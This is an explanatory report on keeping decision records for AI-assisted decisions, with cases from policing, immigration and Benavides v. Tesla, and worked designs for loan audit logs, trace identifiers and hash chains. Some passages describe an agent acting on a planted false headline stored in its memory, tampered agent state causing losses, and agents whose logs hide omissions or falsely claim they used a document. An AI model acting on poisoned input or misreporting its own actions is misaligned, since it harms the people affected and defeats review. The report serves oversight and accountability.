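Few other places have gone as far. Utah's SB 180 requires a disclosure and a certificate of accuracy, according to EFF, while prosecutors in King County, Washington, refuse AI-assisted reports. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) found a small but growing number of departments in that state using AI report-writing tools. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, November 2026) reported that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, had emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in their reports.

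### IPIC and the effort of disagreeing

Software can also affect how people respond to a recommendation by making one response easier than another. The UK Home Office uses Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which immigration action staff should consider next. The tool applies rules the department wrote and returns cases in order of priority. An official then accepts or rejects each recommendation.

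PPC Land's *UK Home Office faces complaint over secretive immigration algorithms* reports that, under the training materials, officials had to explain a rejection but not an acceptance. If accepting a recommendation takes ten seconds and explaining a rejection takes three minutes, an official who rejects ten of the day's 60 recommendations would spend about half an hour more than one who accepts them all, which gives an official who is unsure a reason to accept.

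The missing explanations also make the decisions harder to review. If the official accepts 57 of the 60 recommendations, a reviewer can't tell whether the recommendations were good or the official stopped reading them. The official gives written reasons only for the other three, where it is already clear that a human exercised judgment. Lawyers for migrants, quoted by the campaign group Privacy International, complain that Home Office records lack detail and that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons.

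The Home Office disputes the impression that software is making the decisions, according to ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024). It says IPIC recommends only which case to work on, not whether to grant an application or bail. The department says it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and checks a random sample of the data and rules each year. Even when staff accept a recommendation, the action doesn't happen until someone enters it in the main casework system.

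The regulator accepted this account and allowed the Home Office to withhold parts of the user guides, reasoning that people could use them to evade immigration controls. Even with the extra step, an entry in the casework system shows that an official went ahead with the action but may not give the reason for choosing that person. The annual check covers the tool's data and rules, not why an official agreed with a particular result.

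Privacy International filed a complaint with the data protection regulator about IPIC and a second tool on 18 August 2025. Computer Weekly reported that the complaint could lead to a ban on using the algorithms unlawfully. In October 2026, Chiusi's *Automated Discrimination* still listed IPIC among the tools being trialled or used in the UK immigration system.

Asking staff to explain some acceptances as well would be a simple way to reduce the imbalance. If the software chose one acceptance in twenty at random, the official in the example would write about three more explanations each day. Reviewers would then have reasons for a fair sample of acceptances.

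### The working notes behind Chinook

Canada's immigration department has faced a similar dispute over Chinook, an Excel-based tool that displays information from many visa and permit applications in a spreadsheet. Officers can read an application there, make notes and prepare a decision. They then transfer the decision and final notes to the department's main case system. The department reportedly did not keep the working notes, so a reviewer would see the officer's final reasons but not what the officer first wrote or later removed.

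The department told Parliament in 2022 that Chinook contained no artificial intelligence and that officers made every decision. Even if that is true, the notes matter. If a tool supplies standard wording for refusals, an early note in the officer's own words could be the best evidence of whether the officer considered the individual application.

Applicants have gone to the Federal Court to challenge decisions made with Chinook. In Haghshenas v. Canada (2023), the court treated the use of the software as irrelevant to fairness because an officer had made the decision. The court's task was to judge whether that decision was reasonable on the record. This test is sensible when the record contains everything that mattered, but it gives an applicant little help if the missing notes would have shown that the stated reasons were incomplete.

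### Facial recognition searches left out of case files

Sometimes the record omits the AI system altogether. Police may run a crime scene photograph through facial recognition software, which returns a list of people with similar faces. A detective may then pick one and show that person's photograph to a witness. If the witness identifies that person and the report mentions only the witness, the identification looks independent of the software.

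A Washington Post investigation in October 2024 found that this kind of omission was common. Reporters obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations in which police in 15 states had used facial recognition. Officers often obscured the search in their reports, for example by writing that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means". In Evansville, Indiana, police attributed one identification to a man's tattoos, long hair and earlier booking photographs. Police in Coral Springs, Florida, told officers not to mention the software in their reports.

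Police departments commonly describe a facial recognition match as a tip that officers must confirm by other means, and they don't normally list every tip in a report. But the tip can affect the confirmation. The software searches for people who look like the suspect, so a witness who sees the chosen photograph may well mistake an innocent lookalike for the culprit. To assess that risk, a defence lawyer needs the original image, the full list of candidates and the defendant's place on it. If the defendant ranked seventh, for example, the lawyer could ask what police did about the six candidates ranked higher.

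The law has begun to require some disclosure of facial recognition searches. In State v. Arteaga (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence information about the software and database behind a match. A Maryland law in force since October 2024 requires the state to tell defendants when facial recognition was used and forbids police to make an arrest based on a match alone. But prosecutors may not know that a search took place, and so can't disclose it, if the detective never recorded it.

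### What to record about a human action

For the declined loan, the lender would need six things. All of them can mislead:

| What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| The recommendation as shown | The program may log a result that never reached the screen |
| The final choice | A shared login may attribute it to the wrong person |
| The difference between the two | A small change in wording may reverse the meaning |
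| The reason | Staff may choose it out of habit |
| The time spent | An open file isn't necessarily one that somebody is reading |
| The person's authority that day | Today's staff list may show a later role |

Whether an override is proper can depend on the authority of the employee who made it. If only senior underwriters may decline a loan that the system has approved, the lender must record the underwriter's rank at the time of the override. Otherwise, an unauthorised override would look valid if the underwriter were later promoted.

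Software can calculate the difference between two texts, but not how much the difference matters. Deleting "not" from a 400-word police report changes 0.25% of the words and may turn a denial into a confession. Draft One lets agencies require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words in a draft, and its guide counts moving words as a change. At the lowest setting, an officer could satisfy the rule for a 400-word draft by rearranging 40 words without checking any facts, while an officer whose draft was already accurate would have to make needless changes. Storing both texts and letting a reviewer compare them is more useful.

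The recorded reason for an override may be imprecise. Many systems offer a menu of codes, and a busy underwriter may always pick the first one that is roughly right. The lender can test for this by changing the order of the menu. If "income not verified" accounts for 70% of overrides at the top of the list and 20% at the bottom, its position explains much of its use. A free-text box allows a more precise answer, though staff may paste the same sentence every time. The best reasons refer to something a reviewer can check, such as "contract shows start date of January 2025". Someone can still deliberately enter a false reason, but the reviewer will know which document to look for.

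Review time is the least reliable of the six. A file may stay open for 20 minutes while the underwriter is at lunch, and another review may take only 30 seconds because the underwriter read the application the day before. People will leave files open if managers treat short reviews as careless, and will read less if managers treat long ones as inefficient. Pressure to read less is likely wherever an organisation buys a tool to save time. The police chief of Boulder, Colorado, told the COPS Office of the US Justice Department that AI had substantially reduced the time spent writing reports, but the California committee cites a randomised trial that found no measurable saving. The committee suggests that careful review may use up the time the software saves, in which case an agency that insists on faster reports is partly asking officers to review them less carefully.

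Staff can also reasonably object that a record of their decisions can be used for surveillance. A log detailed enough to show whether an underwriter read a payslip can also show how often they took a break. Employees who expect managers to count their overrides may stop disagreeing with the system. The lender can limit these problems by recording only actions that affect a decision, not keystrokes or mouse movements. It can also keep the records out of routine performance reviews and let staff see and correct entries about themselves, with each correction added beside the original.

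The lender could resolve the third history without recording the time. A reviewer could tell from the recommendation on the screen and the final choice whether the underwriter overrode the system, and the reason and the authority would help them judge whether the override was justified. The time would be worth recording for bulk actions, because the other fields wouldn't show that an underwriter had accepted 50 recommendations in the same second. Nobody could have read them all in that second, although someone may have checked them carefully beforehand.

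## Connected systems, outside suppliers and AI agents

The complaints officer has to combine entries from two of the lender's own programs to confirm an override. A full history of the declined loan could require records from five systems, two of which belong to other companies.

### One application in five systems

Suppose the lender's software took the income and the years in the job from the customer database, then bought a report on the applicant's debts from a credit bureau. It sent the report to a hosted language model, which added up the monthly payments, and saved the total of €858. A rules engine, which is a program that applies the lender's formula and policies, calculated the score and produced a recommendation. A case-management system then showed the recommendation to the underwriter and stored the outcome. The surviving logs might contain this:

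| System | Log entry for 12 March | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Customer 4471 read at 14:49 | Which application the reading was for |
| Credit bureau | Report B-20931 sent at 13:50 | The lender's application number |
| Hosted model | "Total: 858" at 14:51 | The text the model received and its full reply |
| Rules engine | Recommendation sent at 14:52 | The cut-off and the version of the rules |
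| Case management | Case 88104 declined at 15:00 | Which recommendation was on the screen |

All five entries can be accurate and still be hard to match to the same loan application. If the applicant also asked for a credit card that afternoon, customer 4471 appears in the database log twice, and the officer has to guess which entry belongs to the loan. The bureau files its reports under its own reference numbers, so its staff can't find this report by the lender's application number.

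The systems' timestamps also differ. The bureau logs in Coordinated Universal Time, an hour behind the lender's local time in March, so its 13:50 is the lender's 14:50. A one-hour difference is fairly easy to spot, but a difference of a few minutes can mislead. If the rules engine's clock ran ten minutes fast, the log would show the 14:52 recommendation at 15:02, after the refusal at 15:00. A reviewer might conclude that the underwriter had decided before seeing any score.

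Without the request and reply, the officer may not be able to find the cause of the refusal. Suppose the true debt payments were €668, and the €858 total counts a €190 car loan payment twice. The score would then have been about 574 even on the lower income of €2,451, which meets either cut-off. The bureau may have listed the loan twice, or the model may have added it twice. "Total: 858" doesn't show which, so the officer doesn't know which company to ask for a correction.

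Without the configuration of the rules engine, the officer can't explain why the application took the path it did. For example, the lender might send applications with scores within ten points of the cut-off to an underwriter and let software decide the rest. Scientists have the same problem when a model chooses which simulation to run next. Alnasir (2026) points out in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* that a record that task B followed task A doesn't explain why the system chose B over C. Explaining that choice requires recording at least the model version, the state of the inputs, the rule or threshold, and the resulting choice.

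### Trace identifiers and where they break

A *trace identifier* is a code that systems pass to one another so that someone can later join their records of one decision. The lender's first program creates a random code when the application arrives and attaches it to every request. Each system that receives the code writes it in its log and passes it on. Each log entry for an operation, which engineers call a *span*, also has its own number and the number of the span that triggered it. The officer can search five logs for one code and put the entries in order of cause and effect. This works even if the systems' clocks disagree, because a reply can't come before its request.

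OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span, the record of a single operation, for each call to a generative model. They recommend naming the span after the operation and the model the application requested. With automatic routing, that may not be the model that answered.

The code often stops at the boundary between two companies. The bureau's software may ignore a code it doesn't recognise, or deliberately replace it so that outsiders can't write into the bureau's logs. The lender can restore the link with little effort by saving the bureau's reference, B-20931, next to its own code.

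Batch jobs can break the trace in a different way. When a lender sends the bureau 5,000 applications overnight in one file, the lender's monitoring tool may assign one code to the whole job. If the bureau can't find the third applicant, its reply may contain only 4,999 rows. A program that matches rows by position will then give the third applicant the fourth applicant's debts, and so on to the end of the file. Including an application number in every row and matching on it would prevent this error and let a reviewer trace each applicant separately.

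Copying and pasting breaks the chain. When the underwriter copies an AI assistant's answer into the case notes, the code isn't copied with it. A reviewer might find the original by searching for the same words, but not if the underwriter rephrased them. A button that inserts the answer with its code would help, as long as staff find it quicker than copying.

A long delay can also break the trace, because engineers designed traces for requests that take seconds. If the underwriter opens the case the next morning, the software will probably start a new trace. The lender therefore also needs to put the application number in every trace.

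### How small gaps add up

Five systems, each with a request and a reply, make ten handovers. Suppose each handover is recorded and joinable 98% of the time, and a failure at one doesn't affect the others. A reviewer can then follow 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of decisions from end to end. Out of 10,000 decisions, about 1,830 have at least one gap. For a reviewer to follow 98% of decisions, the lender would need each handover to be recorded and joinable about 99.8% of the time.

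Real failures tend to cluster, which changes the result. Reviewers can follow 98% of decisions if the same 2% fail at every handover, but only 80% if no decision fails more than once. The lender can't calculate the overall figure from the ten separate success rates, because they are identical in both cases.

When gaps cluster in the same decisions, more decisions have complete records overall, but the incomplete ones may be those that most need a review. During an outage at the bureau, for example, the lender's software might fall back on old reports while repeated requests overload the logging system. Decisions made during the outage would then be the most likely to be wrong and the hardest to trace. Or the gaps might all affect people who apply on paper. If these applicants are older on average, the lender would struggle to investigate a complaint that it treats older people unfairly.

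### Why monitoring tools leave gaps on purpose

Many organisations already have tools that collect traces, but engineers use these tools to find slow or broken software. The usual settings suit that purpose, so the traces may not be adequate as decision records.

An organization may set its monitoring tool to keep only one trace in a hundred to save money. From a million requests, that leaves 10,000 traces, which is enough to measure the average delay, but any particular applicant's request has a 99% chance of having no trace. Some tools wait until a request has finished and then keep the trace if the request was slow or produced an error. A quick but wrong refusal counts as a success, so its trace is no more likely to be kept than that of any other quick request that didn't produce an error.

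Traces that survive sampling may not last long. If the lender's tool deletes them after 30 days, the trace from 12 March disappears on 11 April, two days after an employee changed the income figure and months before the officer opens the file.

Even when a trace survives, it may not include the text of prompts and responses. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI events* allows monitoring software to record this text only if the application has enabled it. This is because users may type in personal details that they don't want to reach a monitoring system, and because long prompts can be large and sending them adds load. OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository for the current conventions, which in August 2026 were still in development and had no official release. According to the software company TrueFoundry, they now allow an application to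 record the chat history, settings, inputs and outputs separately from the main trace, but this is optional and isn't yet available in every programming language.

This default is sensible for monitoring, because a loan prompt may contain a salary and a home address that engineers don't need to see. Other tools, such as AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, record inputs and outputs unless a developer turns this off. Two lenders that use the same model could therefore have very different evidence because of a setting that neither checked. *GenAI Semantic Conventions*, an undated guide, lists capturing content during development but omitting it in production as a common approach, which would leave a lender without the inputs and outputs for its real customers.

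### Agents that act on earlier information

An AI agent may call many tools for one application and choose each step based on earlier results. Each tool result is therefore an input to every later step, and it often can't be retrieved again. A new credit bureau report would show the applicant's current debts, and in some countries the request itself is recorded on the credit file, so repeating the check can change the data being checked.

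Saving the tool results doesn't guarantee that a replay will match. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, the survey of trading agents, describes an experiment that reran financial agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times. The most advanced models were between 50% and 96% repeatable. Small models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate, so a model chosen for repeatability alone could be consistently wrong.

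Agents can also store notes from one session and use them in a later one. The survey's invented agent, the one that buys shares after reading an altered headline, does this with shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA (NVDA):

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", reaches the agent, which stores the belief that the outlook is positive |
| 3 | The agent uses the belief and buys 2,000 shares |
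| 4 | The agent makes an unrelated bond trade |
| 5 | The agent uses the belief again and orders 1,000 more shares, of which the broker delivers 800 |
| 9 | A loss leads to a review |

A reviewer who checked only the news from Day 5 would find nothing wrong, because the false headline arrived four days earlier. The agent's stated reason, "Upgrade signals upside", sounds reasonable but doesn't identify the source. A log of changes to the agent's memory would lead back to the headline, and the original news feed would show that no such headline existed. The reviewer could then search forward for every order that used the belief, finding the orders on Days 3 and 5 and ruling out the bond trade. The broker's statement would reveal a separate error, since it shows 2,800 shares and the agent's books show 3,000.

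No agent design in the survey records which later decisions relied on which belief. In one experiment the survey cites, tampering with an agent's stored state led to a 61% loss while the risk controls failed, and false memories persisted across sessions. In another, the median loss from a successful attack was zero, so a firm that investigated only after losing money would miss many corrupted decisions.

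A lending agent could spread a mistake in the same way. It might read in January that a factory will close, store "employer unstable", and in March count this against another applicant who works for the same company. The second applicant's file would not mention the factory. The agent's current memory may not help either, because some designs let memories fade or rewrite them as new results arrive, so the earlier version can be lost as it was with the overwritten income field.

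Long tasks create another gap, because software often replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary when it grows too long for the model. For example, the applicant might explain early on that a loan costing €200 a month will end in April, and the summary might keep only "debts: €858 a month". The agent would use €858 from then on. A reviewer who read the full conversation would find the explanation and might reasonably assume the agent had taken it into account. The lender therefore has to keep the summary as well, and record when it replaced the original text.

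Agents can also delegate. The lending agent might ask a research agent whether the employer is financially sound and get a one-sentence reply. The searches behind that reply are in the research agent's log, which another company may hold. Even with records of what every agent did, the source of an error can be hard to find. The survey cites a test on failed runs by groups of agents, in which the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

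The survey proposes recording explicit links, for example that a belief came from a headline, that an order used the belief, or that one agent gave a task to another. Each link would be labeled as observed, declared or inferred. The label matters because an agent may claim to have used a document when it did not.

### Who must explain and who holds the evidence

When the applicant complains, the lender has to answer, but the bureau, the model provider and the maker of the rules engine may each hold part of the evidence. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis by Jankov and Piernot published by the privacy association IAPP in November 2026, argues that EU law is getting better at establishing which organisation has the legal duty. But the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Jankov and Piernot observe that companies often log what goes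 into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, retrieved documents, thresholds or later processing that shaped the result. Responsibility for updates and configuration may also be divided between companies, so none has a complete list of changes.

The lender could ask its suppliers for the missing parts, but a supplier may refuse, may have deleted them, or may wrongly believe it never had them. A fatal car crash in Florida led to a long dispute over the last of these problems.

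### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S equipped with the driver-assistance system Autopilot went through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 miles per hour while its driver, George McGee, was reaching for a dropped phone. It hit a parked car, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defective.

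After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally packs its data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company, which can use it to make a video of what the system detected. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the plaintiffs began requesting the crash data and the video in May 2023. Tesla normally lists each snapshot under the number of the car's Autopilot computer and stores the unpacked files under a trip number. Tesla said that it had searched for both the snapshot and the unpacked files, found front-camera footage and some logs but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one.

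In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's control units from the Florida Highway Patrol. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post report by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes how a hacker known as greentheonly then examined a copy of the Autopilot unit's contents. He had strongly opposed Tesla's suggestion to switch the unit on, because starting it could trigger updates and put the data at risk. Within minutes he found the key data, which the car had routinely marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Tesla later acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

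The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to destroy it. An Autopilot engineer testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the company's copy. Tesla's lawyer called its handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but she wasn't persuaded that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence. She ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs related to the missing data. She refused to decide the case against Tesla as a punishment, partly because the plaintiffs had everything they had asked for by then and the trial was three months away.

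Even with the recovered data, the two sides disagreed about who was to blame. In the video, the system detected a vehicle from about 170 feet away, a distance a car covers in just under two seconds at 62 miles per hour. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and liable for $243 million.

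Tesla (2025) asked the court to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial, arguing that the dispute over the data was irrelevant to whether the car was defective and had turned the jury against the company. It also said that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that the relevant data had not been deleted or corrupted. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports Tesla's appeal, lists it as pending on its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), where the latest entry is dated 9 July 2026.

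According to the court, two failed searches kept the snapshot from the plaintiffs for well over a year, even though it was on Tesla's servers. An empty search result can mean that a record never existed, that someone deleted it, or that it is stored under another number. The plaintiffs could show which of these had happened only because the police had kept a second copy outside Tesla's control. A second copy may no longer be enough, since greentheonly says Tesla has tightened access and he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today. A lender that uses a hosted model has no equivalent of the control unit to examine.

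### What a deployer can demand by contract

A *deployer*, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, has the most bargaining power before it signs. The lender could ask for the following terms:

| What the supplier agrees to do | The problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Log the lender's trace identifier and return its own reference | Neither company can find the other's record |
| Report the model version and settings behind each answer, and announce changes with dates | One model name may cover several configurations |
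| Keep records for as long as applicants can bring a complaint | The supplier deletes traces after 30 days |
| Suspend deletion when the lender reports a dispute | Routine deletion continues during an investigation |
| Search by account and time as well as by identifier, and describe the search | A failed search looks like a missing record |
| Let an independent expert inspect records in confidence | The supplier refuses because of trade secrets |
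| Require the same of its own suppliers, and hand over records when the contract ends | Evidence is lost with a subcontractor or a closed account |

The search term would have been useful in the Tesla case, because with a description of the search, the plaintiffs would have known early on that Tesla had relied on two index numbers.

A small lender is unlikely to get all of this from a large model provider, which may offer every customer the same terms. Some terms also conflict with others the lender may want. If it has chosen zero data retention to protect applicants' privacy, it generally can't expect the provider to produce an old prompt. And if a supplier breaks its promise to keep a record, the lender may be able to claim compensation, but the applicant still won't get an explanation.

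The lender should therefore use its bargaining power mainly to get facts that only the supplier can see, such as the exact model version and changes to the supplier's servers. The lender can save all other data as it passes through its own software. The bureau's report passed through that software at 14:50 on 12 March, and a saved copy would have shown the officer whether the report listed the car loan twice.

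## A decision record that joins all the inputs

A good decision record collects everything about one decision under one identifier, while the lender is still making that decision. Even if the lender saves the bureau's report, the payslip, the prompt, the cut-off and the underwriter's choice, they are of little use to a complaints officer who can't tell which decision they belonged to.

### Writing the record as the case proceeds

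The software should open the record when the application arrives, by creating a case number and a trace identifier and writing the first entry. If it waited until the decision, an application that stalled because of a crash or a faulty form would leave no record, and the applicant might well complain. The lender can also give the applicant the case number as a receipt, so that someone outside the lender can prove the case existed.

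The software then adds each input to the record as it is used, with its source, version and time, because the customer table or the search index may have changed by the evening. It is also much easier to record where a figure came from while the program is still handling it.

The software saves the model's output to the record before showing it to anyone, so every attempt leaves an entry. If it saved the output only when the underwriter confirmed a choice, an underwriter could see a recommendation to approve, close the window, change an input and run the score again, and the record would contain only the second recommendation. A separate entry records what the screen displayed.

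The lender records the underwriter's response, even an acceptance, in its own entry and leaves the recorded AI output unchanged. If both shared one field, the underwriter's "decline" would overwrite the AI's "approve".

The record closes before the decision takes effect, which for a loan means before the lender sends the refusal or pays out the money. The software checks for every required entry at closing, because staff can easily replace a missing payslip while the case is open but probably not a year later. One more entry then confirms that the lender sent the decision letter, because a decision can be on record without ever reaching the applicant.

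Later corrections become new entries, and the old ones stay as they were. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) likewise proposes that once software has sealed a record, any later information goes into a linked entry. When an employee changed the income to €2,860 on 9 April, the lender's software could have searched for every decision that used the old figure and added the new figure and a recalculated score to each record. The lender would have discovered the problem 28 days after the refusal, without waiting for a complaint.

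### The complete record of the declined loan

Suppose the lender had kept such a record and the low income figure had caused the refusal. Applications within ten points of the cut-off go to an underwriter.

| Entry | Time | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 March, 11:12 | Case opened | Case 88104, customer 4471, trace identifier, loan of €20,000 |
| 2 | 10 March, 11:20 | Payslip | Image file and its hash; recognised text of the whole page, including "gross pay 2,451"; version of the text recognition software |
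| 3 | 12 March, 14:49 | Customer data used | Income €2,451, taken from entry 2; two years in job; no blanks filled in |
| 4 | 12 March, 14:50 | Credit report | Full copy of report B-20931 |
| 5 | 12 March, 14:51 | Debt payments | €858 a month; prompt, full reply, model version and settings; first and only attempt |
| 6 | 12 March, 14:52 | Score and recommendation | Score 551; formula with starting value 640 and weights −300 and 8; cut-off 560 and the number of the settings entry behind it; "decline"; sent to an underwriter because the score was within ten points |
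| 7 | 12 March, 14:52 | Shown on screen | "Decline, score 551, cut-off 560", to underwriter 17 |
| 8 | 12 March, 14:58 | Human action | Recommendation accepted by underwriter 17, authorised that day to decide loans of this size |
| 9 | 12 March, 15:00 | Record closed | Declined; all required entries present |
| 10 | 12 March, 15:04 | Decision sent | Refusal letter and its reference number |
| 11 | 9 April, 10:30 | Correction | Income was €2,860; recalculated score 566; case sent for review |

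The cut-off of 560 in entry 6 rules out the history in which the lender used a higher cut-off. Entries 7 and 8 rule out an override, because the screen showed a recommendation to decline and the underwriter accepted it. The income of €2,451 also contradicts both histories, in which the income was already €2,860. If someone suspects that the software copied the income wrongly, the officer can still exclude both histories using entries 6 to 8.

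With all seven numbers in the record, the officer can repeat the calculation: 640 − 300 × (858 ÷ 2,451) + 8 × 2 = 551. The link from entry 3 to entry 2 leads to the payslip image, which shows €2,860. The officer can tell the applicant that the lender's software misread the payslip, and can start checking other payslips from the same employer.

Entry 8 doesn't show whether the underwriter opened the payslip before accepting the recommendation, and nothing in the record explains why the software misread it.

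### When the software can't save an entry

Sooner or later a disk will fill up or a database will crash during a case. The lender can stop the decision until the software can save entries again, which engineers call failing closed. Or it can fail open, which means letting the decision go ahead, queuing the missing entry and flagging the gap.

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested Oathpost, a system that decides whether AI agents may use particular tools. Oathpost saves each decision in a database before it answers. If it can't save the decision, it returns an error, and a setting determines whether the agent's action stops or goes ahead. If the action is allowed to go ahead, the program on the customer's side first writes a "gap marker" to its own disk, noting that the action had no recorded decision.

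The main experiment had 70 runs and 155,946 requests. It covered 13 kinds of fault, such as a crashed database, a broken network connection and full storage, and included fault-free runs for comparison. After each run, Shaw compared the stored records with a separate list of the answers that the requesting program had received. Every decision on that list appeared in the records exactly once.

Shaw then changed a setting so that the database reported an entry as saved before it was on disk. Over five runs with a database crash, seven decisions disappeared from the records after the requesting program had received them. A programmer might choose this setting to make the system faster, so a lender that wants to fail closed should check how its database is configured.

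A system that fails closed can still record decisions that never take effect. In the main experiment, Oathpost recorded decisions for 287 requests that got no answer, and 4,548 answers arrived after the two-second limit at which the customer's program would normally give up. An auditor could wrongly assume that all these decisions took effect, so the loan record has a separate entry for sending the letter.

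Queues can lose entries or duplicate them. Shaw points out that OPA, a widely used program for applying policies, holds its decision logs in memory and drops the oldest entries when the space runs out. The developers of a gateway for language models reported that their first queue had silently lost data in production. Writing the queue to disk, as Oathpost does with its gap markers, reduces this risk. When Oathpost was slow, 65 actions were recorded twice, once by the program that had stopped waiting and once by the server that was still working. Software can recognise these pairs if every entry about an action carries that action's own number.

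If the record can't be saved, a lender should hold most loan decisions until it can. An applicant loses little if the answer comes an hour later, while a missing record can't be recreated. A hospital that uses AI to decide which emergency patients to see first can't wait for a database, so it should go ahead, flag the gap and have someone complete the record the same day, marked as written afterwards. A benefits agency could let approvals through with a flag and hold back refusals, because a delayed payment can do more harm than an approval with an incomplete record. Whatever an organisation chooses, it has to check the default, which in Oathpost is to let the action go ahead.

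### How a hash chain reveals changes

A complete record can still change after the lender closes it. An employee with access to the database might want to hide a mistake once a complaint arrives. A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of each new one:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry(i))

Here h(i) is the hash stored with entry i, and H is the function that calculates it. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses an agreed starting value, which is the word "GENESIS" in the software by Ojewale and colleagues.

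Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, but a toy function shows the principle. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 0.

| Entry | Calculation | Stored hash | Hash if the income were €2,860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Income 2,451 | 31 × 0 + 2,451 = 2,451 | 451 | 860 |
| 2. Score 551 | 31 × 451 + 551 = 14,532 | 532 | 211 |
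| 3. Accepted by underwriter 17 | 31 × 532 + 17 = 16,509 | 509 | 558 |

Suppose someone changes the income to €2,860 but leaves the stored hashes alone. Anyone who recalculates the first hash gets 860 instead of 451 and knows that the entry has changed. A more careful forger also replaces the three hashes with 860, 211 and 558. The chain is then consistent, and the lender's own files contain no sign of the change. But if an outsider has a copy of the original final hash, 509, it won't match 558.

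The toy function is easy to cheat, because an income of €3,451 would also give 451. With a proper function such as SHA-256, finding a different entry with the same hash is impractical. The software also has to write each entry in a fixed format, since "2451" and "2451.00" are the same amount but have different hashes.

The outsider needs only the latest hash, which contains no readable personal data. In *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, an outside service timestamps a checkpoint of the records at regular intervals. Operators of *aiAuthZ* (2026), a similar system, can copy the latest hash to storage that doesn't allow overwriting. The lender could also print the closing hash on the decision letter, so each applicant has a copy for their own case. Entries written since the last outside copy remain exposed, and in Shaw's tests there were up to several hundred of these at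 a time.

If every case has its own chain, someone could delete a whole case without disturbing the others. The lender can detect this by adding each case's closing hash to a common chain. Deleting case 88104 would then leave a closing hash with no matching record.

### What a valid chain doesn't prove

A hash chain can't show that the record is complete. Suppose the lender's software never wrote the third entry in the example. The latest hash and the outsider's copy would both be 532, and every check would pass even though the underwriter's response was missing. After the database crashes in Shaw's experiment, the chains with the seven missing decisions passed verification too.

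Some checks accept even more obvious gaps. *PerceptFence* (2026) describes software that controls what an AI assistant receives when a user shares a screen. Its verification function accepts a log that is empty or missing its newest entries. The paper acknowledges this and doesn't present the chain as proof that the log is complete.

To find omissions, organisations need a second record that someone else writes. Zhao cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications in an AI agent's logs. A hash chain kept by the software that ran the agent flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. Zhao recommends that organisations name a second writer for every important kind of action and routinely compare the two records.

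For the lender, the second writer could be the company that prints its letters. If the company printed more refusals in a week than the common chain contains for that week, some refusals went out without a closed record. The comparison covers only decisions that reach the printer, so a refusal an employee gave by telephone might appear in neither list.

Nor does the chain show that an entry was true: the misread "gross pay 2,451" has a perfectly valid hash.

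### Four published designs

These records have no settled standard yet. According to Zhao, the international standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a final draft in September 2026. Researchers have published several designs. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes one, and three more appeared in 2026: Solozobov's Decision Event Schema, the audit trails of Ojewale and colleagues, and Nakrani's AuditWeave.

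| Design | What it records | How its authors tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Event Schema (Solozobov) | One structured record for each decision | Estimates from other systems' published speeds |
| Audit trails (Ojewale and colleagues) | Changes to models and settings, and who approved them | A small working program with examples |
| AuditWeave (Nakrani) | Steps from source document to conclusion, each linked to the evidence before it | Speed measurements and 2,000 planted alterations |
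| PROV-AGENT (Souza and colleagues) | Prompts, model calls, tool use and data, joined in a graph | Example queries on a 3D-printing process |

The Decision Event Schema is the closest to the loan record. Its six groups of fields cover the inputs, the rules or model, the other systems involved, data quality and model confidence, human overrides, and times and hashes. For an override, it requires the original output, the new output, the person, the reason and the time.

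If there was no override, the schema requires only the value "false", so an accepted recommendation and one that nobody looked at could have identical records. The schema also has no dedicated field for a cut-off, so the lender would have to store it as an input or look it up from the rule version.

In a later paper, Solozobov judges that, without extra logging, systems with fixed rules can fill five of the six groups, systems that combine rules with machine learning can fill three, machine learning with human review can fill one, and teams of AI agents can fill none. Extra logging could partly fill two of the groups for agent teams. These ratings are one researcher's judgments about typical systems, and the paper leaves testing to future work. The ranking is plausible, and it suggests that the lender's one-line formula is among the easiest systems to record.

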